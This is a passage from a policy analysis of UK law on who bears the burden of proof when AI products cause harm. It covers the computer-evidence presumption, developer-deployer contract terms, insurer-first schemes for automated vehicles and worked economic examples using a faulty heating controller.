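Restoring section 69 unchanged could slow many trials. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* points out that the old wording might now cover every text message, email and social media post. The ministry preferred to limit any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI.

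Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. Her revised amendment in March would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

During the March debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister about other countries. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot noted that criminal trials there had not stopped. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the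 minister planned to act through court rules instead.

Those rules would probably change little. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but the drafts only encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and changed nothing on computer evidence. The presumption therefore still stands as of December 2026.

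### Civil claims over AI

It is less clear whether the presumption applies in civil courts, where people sue over harm from AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that Parliament repealed the civil counterpart of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption took its place. But *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) describes the presumption as a general rule of English courts and as relevant to payment disputes, in which a customer may deny making a transaction that the bank's computer recorded. Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at the civil rules as well.

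If the presumption does apply, both sides in the heating case might want to use it, because neither would want to prove first that the logging software had worked. The household would rely on the log to prove that the controller turned off the heating, and the developer would rely on it to prove what the sensor reported.

The developer might go further and argue that the court must presume that the model itself worked properly. But a log can accurately record a shut-off that was a serious mistake, so an accurate log doesn't show that the model's decision was safe. If a heating controller lets a house freeze, that is itself some evidence that something went wrong. A new presumption for AI should state that it takes priority over the older one on whether the product was faulty. Otherwise, the household could ask the court to presume a defect while the developer asked it to presume that the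 model had worked properly.

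## Who should carry the burden, and what it costs

A developer can usually investigate its model better than anyone else, but the six-month rule puts the burden of proof on the retailer. A shop that sells heating controllers may know no more about the model inside them than its customers do. There are still good reasons to put the burden on the retailer, though some are weaker for AI.

### Why consumer law picks the retailer

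A buyer knows who the retailer is, has a contract with it and can usually sue it close to home. The buyer doesn't have to work out whether the fault began with a factory, an importer or a component maker. If the retailer has to pay, it can claim from its supplier, which can claim from the next firm up the chain. In principle, the cost ends up with the business that caused the fault.

Having a defendant in the UK may matter more for AI than for kettles. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdictional reach, develop most of the advanced models. A household can sue a UK shop far more easily than a developer in China.

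Recovering the money from suppliers is harder. The six-month rule applies only between a trader and a consumer, so a retailer that sues its own supplier has to prove that the fault was there originally. If nobody can find out when the fault in the controller arose, the retailer could lose to the household and then to its supplier.

That is tolerable when the product costs £200. But if the presumption also covered the £12,000 of water damage, and the retailer made £20 on each controller, one claim it could not pass on would wipe out its profit on 600 sales.

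Parliament could fix this by giving the retailer the same presumption against its supplier, and so on up the chain to the developer. The household would still only have to sue the retailer, and the burden would end up with the business that has the evidence. But the chain would break if one firm in it had gone bankrupt or excluded its liability by contract. The change also wouldn't help the neighbour, who has no contract with the retailer and needs a rule that applies directly to the developer or manufacturer.

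### Contracts between developers and deployers

The person harmed often has not bought an AI product. The property company that installed the heating model in 500 flats is a deployer, and its tenants may never have heard of the developer. If the company has to pay a tenant £12,000, its contract with the developer largely determines whether it gets the money back. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI.

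AI developers' terms can be very one-sided. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) examined the terms of companies that develop general-purpose AI. All of the companies limited their liability to at most $200 or whatever the customer had paid. Many also required an indemnity, under which the deployer must compensate the developer for certain claims against it. Anthropic's was the broadest, covering essentially any claim related to a business's access to its models, even if the business had not broken the terms. These terms may have changed since 2023.

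Under a $200 cap, the property company would recover about £150 of its £12,000. Small deployers would probably lack the bargaining power to change such terms, as the institute pointed out. Model providers also often pass these terms down through deployers to the final users, according to *Private ordering generative AI and the platformisation paradigm*.

A cap in the deployer's contract does not bind a tenant or neighbour who never agreed to it. They could still sue the developer in negligence or, for a physical product, under the 1987 Act. But even if a court presumed a defect and ordered the developer to pay, an indemnity could let the developer recover the money from the property company. A law that puts the burden on developers therefore also needs to limit these indemnities.

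In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. It found that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. It also said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that UK laws apply to AI mainly when somebody deploys it, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers.

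The committee wants an AI Bill that would impose due diligence duties on every business in the supply chain, with stricter duties for some roles and for more serious risks. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee saw the EU's AI Act as a useful starting point for these duties, and that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them.

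The inquiry was about discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, but the argument about who can prevent harm also applies to damage such as burst pipes. Due diligence duties would not in themselves shift the burden of proof in a claim for damages, but they could give claimants a clearer breach to point to and a record of which checks a developer made.

The government had two months, until 14 November, to reply formally. In earlier evidence published by UK Parliament, it had said that existing liability laws apply to AI in the same way as to any other statistical technology. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, complained that no reply had appeared. Meanwhile, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It suggested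 that the UK may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

Developers are not always the right defendants, though. The property company knows which of its buildings have badly insulated pipes and whether its staff switched off the frost alerts. In the recalls of AI medical devices, too, the most common problems were with how people used the device. It would be fairer for the developer to bear the burden of proof on the model and the deployer to bear it on installation, settings and maintenance.

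A tenant should not have to work out which business in the supply chain is to blame before suing. Mozilla (2025) proposes deciding three things in turn: which type of liability applies, how to share it among the businesses in the chain, and whether to correct for unequal access to information. The businesses could settle their shares after compensating the tenant, who has no stake in how they divide the bill.

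### Paying first and deciding blame later

British law already takes this approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place, the insurer is liable to anyone who suffers damage. If a driverless car swerves into a garden wall and does £12,000 of damage, the wall's owner can claim from the car's insurer by showing that the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself. The owner does not have to prove a defect, an original fault or carelessness.

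The Act covers death, injury and most property damage, but not damage to the car itself. If the injured person was partly to blame, the court reduces the compensation. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened solely because that person carelessly let the car drive itself.

An insurance policy can exclude the policyholder's losses if the accident directly resulted from a prohibited software change that they made or knew about, or if they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay the owner of the wall, but can then recover the money from the policyholder as far as the policy allows.

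Once a judgment, arbitration award or binding agreement has fixed the amount, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the owner of the wall, because that person is under "the same liability" to the insurer. The difficulty of proof therefore passes to the insurer, which still has to show carelessness or a defect to recover from the developer.

An insurer can cope with that better than the owner of a wall can, because it can hire experts, compare accidents across thousands of cars and afford to lose some cases. If it cannot prove its case, its customers share the loss through their premiums. A new presumption of defect for injured people should arguably help insurers too, since their right to recover depends on the injured person's claim.

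The victim still has to prove that the car caused the accident. If a cyclist and a driverless car collide and nobody saw which of them swerved, the cyclist may need the car's records. An amendment debated before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was passed would have presumed, unless proved otherwise, that the vehicle had caused a collision that harmed someone outside it (Browne Jacobson's *Further debates on the Automated Vehicles Bill in the House of Lords* (2024)). The Act contains no such presumption.

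Insurers need the same records to recover their money. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) pointed out that the 2018 Act had no rules on recording vehicle data or giving insurers access to it, whereas Germany required a black box showing whether the driver or the system was in control. The 2024 Act allows authorities to share developers' information with insurers, but Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) notes that the Act left the details for later.

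That detail was still open at the end of 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* (2025), the government was asking how insurers should get data from the driving system to assess claims and recover money from others. Manufacturers were worried about how much they would have to share (Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*). An insurer-first rule therefore also needs a disclosure rule, or the insurer will lack the evidence to prove fault, as the household did.

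Nobody yet knows how well the scheme works. The original Act covers only vehicles on an official list, and by February 2026 the government had not published one, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). The 2024 Act replaces the list with an authorisation system. It also changes the test of insurance, from whether the vehicle is insured to whether an insured person is using it. Most of its operational provisions are due to take effect in the second half of 2027.

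### Could insurers pay first for other AI products?

Some households already have a similar arrangement through buildings insurance. If the family's policy covers the burst pipes, the insurer pays for the ceiling and can then pursue the developer in the family's place. A presumption would then make little difference to the family, and would mainly determine whether the insurer or the developer bears the cost.

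People without insurance would gain more from a compulsory scheme, but it would be harder to set up than the one for cars. Drivers already had to buy insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, compensates victims of uninsured drivers. Neither arrangement exists for heating controllers, so Parliament would have to decide who must buy the cover and who pays when nobody has bought it.

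It is also hard to define the event that triggers payment. A car that hits a wall has plainly done damage, but a heating system may have been right to shut off, and a chatbot's investment advice may have been good even if the user lost money. An insurer that paid every loss involving such products would also cover losses caused only by cold weather or falling share prices. Insurer-first liability suits delivery robots and drones much better, because their accidents resemble those of cars.

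### Who can investigate most cheaply

One economic argument is that the burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence at the lowest cost. Suppose the developer can replay the freezing night for £2,000, while an independent expert would charge the household £15,000 because they would first have to learn how the system works. The household is unlikely to risk £15,000 to recover £12,000, even though the winner can often recover some of its costs. If the burden is on the household, nobody investigates and the developer pays nothing.

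If the burden is on the developer, it has a reason to look. Let q be the chance that the replay clears the controller. Assuming that the developer would otherwise lose, an investigation is worth its cost when:

q × £12,000 > £2,000

So the developer should investigate if q is more than one in six. If the claim were for the neighbour's £3,000 alone, q would have to be more than two in three, and the developer would more often pay without investigating.

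The European Commission found that only a minority of traders insisted on proof from consumers, perhaps for the same reason. Testing a £30 kettle can cost more than replacing it, whoever has the burden of proof.

Investigating a fault would cost a retailer more than it would cost the developer, because the retailer would have to obtain the model and the logs from somebody else. The developer can also spread its costs across claims. If 50 households report the same shut-off, one good investigation may be enough to answer most of their claims. But the deployer may be able to provide evidence about a badly fitted sensor at the lowest cost, which is another reason to divide the burden according to what each business controls.

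### Deterrence and wrongly decided claims

The burden of proof also affects how much a developer will spend on safety. Suppose each flood caused by a faulty controller does £12,000 of damage, and claimants can prove the fault one time in five. The developer expects to pay £2,400 per flood. If a presumption raises the claimants' success rate to four in five, the developer expects to pay £9,600.

If a frost guard adds £5 to the cost of each controller and prevents one flood for every 1,000 controllers, preventing a flood costs £5,000. That is worthwhile for society, because each flood causes £12,000 of damage, but a developer that expects to pay only £2,400 per flood would lose money by fitting the guard. If the developer expects to pay £9,600 per flood, fitting the guard saves it money.

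A presumption also helps people whose floods had another cause. Suppose there are 50 unfounded claims for every 100 valid ones, and the presumption raises the success rate of unfounded claims from 10% to 40%.

| | Without the presumption | With the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims that succeed, out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Unfounded claims that succeed, out of 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Claims with the wrong result | 85 | 40 |
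| Total compensation | £300,000 | £1.2 million |

The presumption more than halves the number of wrong results, but it quadruples the developer's bill. Of the extra £900,000, £720,000 goes to people whose controllers were at fault and £180,000 to people whose controllers were not. The first group previously paid for the damage themselves, so the £720,000 is not a new cost to society. The £180,000 is a transfer to the wrong people, and it does little for safety because a frost guard does not stop floods that the controller did not cause.

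At these success rates, the presumption reduces the number of wrong results as long as there are fewer than two unfounded claims for each valid one. If making claims easier attracted many more people with weak cases, the presumption could do more harm than good. This is a strong reason to make claimants prove something, such as a shut-off in freezing weather, before the burden shifts.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad, although counting them this way treats them as if they were. A valid claim that goes unpaid can leave one family with a £12,000 loss, while a developer can spread the cost of a wrong payment over all its customers. A start-up with 500 customers can't spread it very far, however.

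### Do such rules deter innovation?

Martin reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making software suppliers liable for security failures because it believes this would stifle innovation. The alliance has an interest in the outcome, but its concern has some merit. A developer that expects to pay for damage it did not cause may raise its prices, delay a useful product or keep it out of the UK.

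The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to UK output. If liability rules slowed the spread of AI even slightly, the lost output could exceed the compensation paid. But the committee also argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that inadequate redress is one of the gaps to close. The estimates can therefore be used to argue for or against liability rules, depending on whether fear of being sued or fear of being harmed slows adoption more.

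Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but lack sufficient commercial incentives to do so. When security fails, much of the cost can fall on people other than the software's supplier. Last year's hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Martin, though that figure does not measure how much damage liability would have prevented.

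Insurance premiums would probably rise, especially at first. An insurer that expected to pay £12,000 per flood would need £12 per controller to cover one flood per 1,000 controllers, but only £1.20 to cover one per 10,000. An insurer with no failure records might charge about £12 in either case, so the developer with the safer product would overpay.

Better records would lower that developer's premium, so a duty to keep logs and share them with insurers could save careful developers money. Small firms might need help in the meantime, such as a limit on property claims or a shared insurance pool. If the burden stays on households, they pay through repair bills instead of through the price of the controller.
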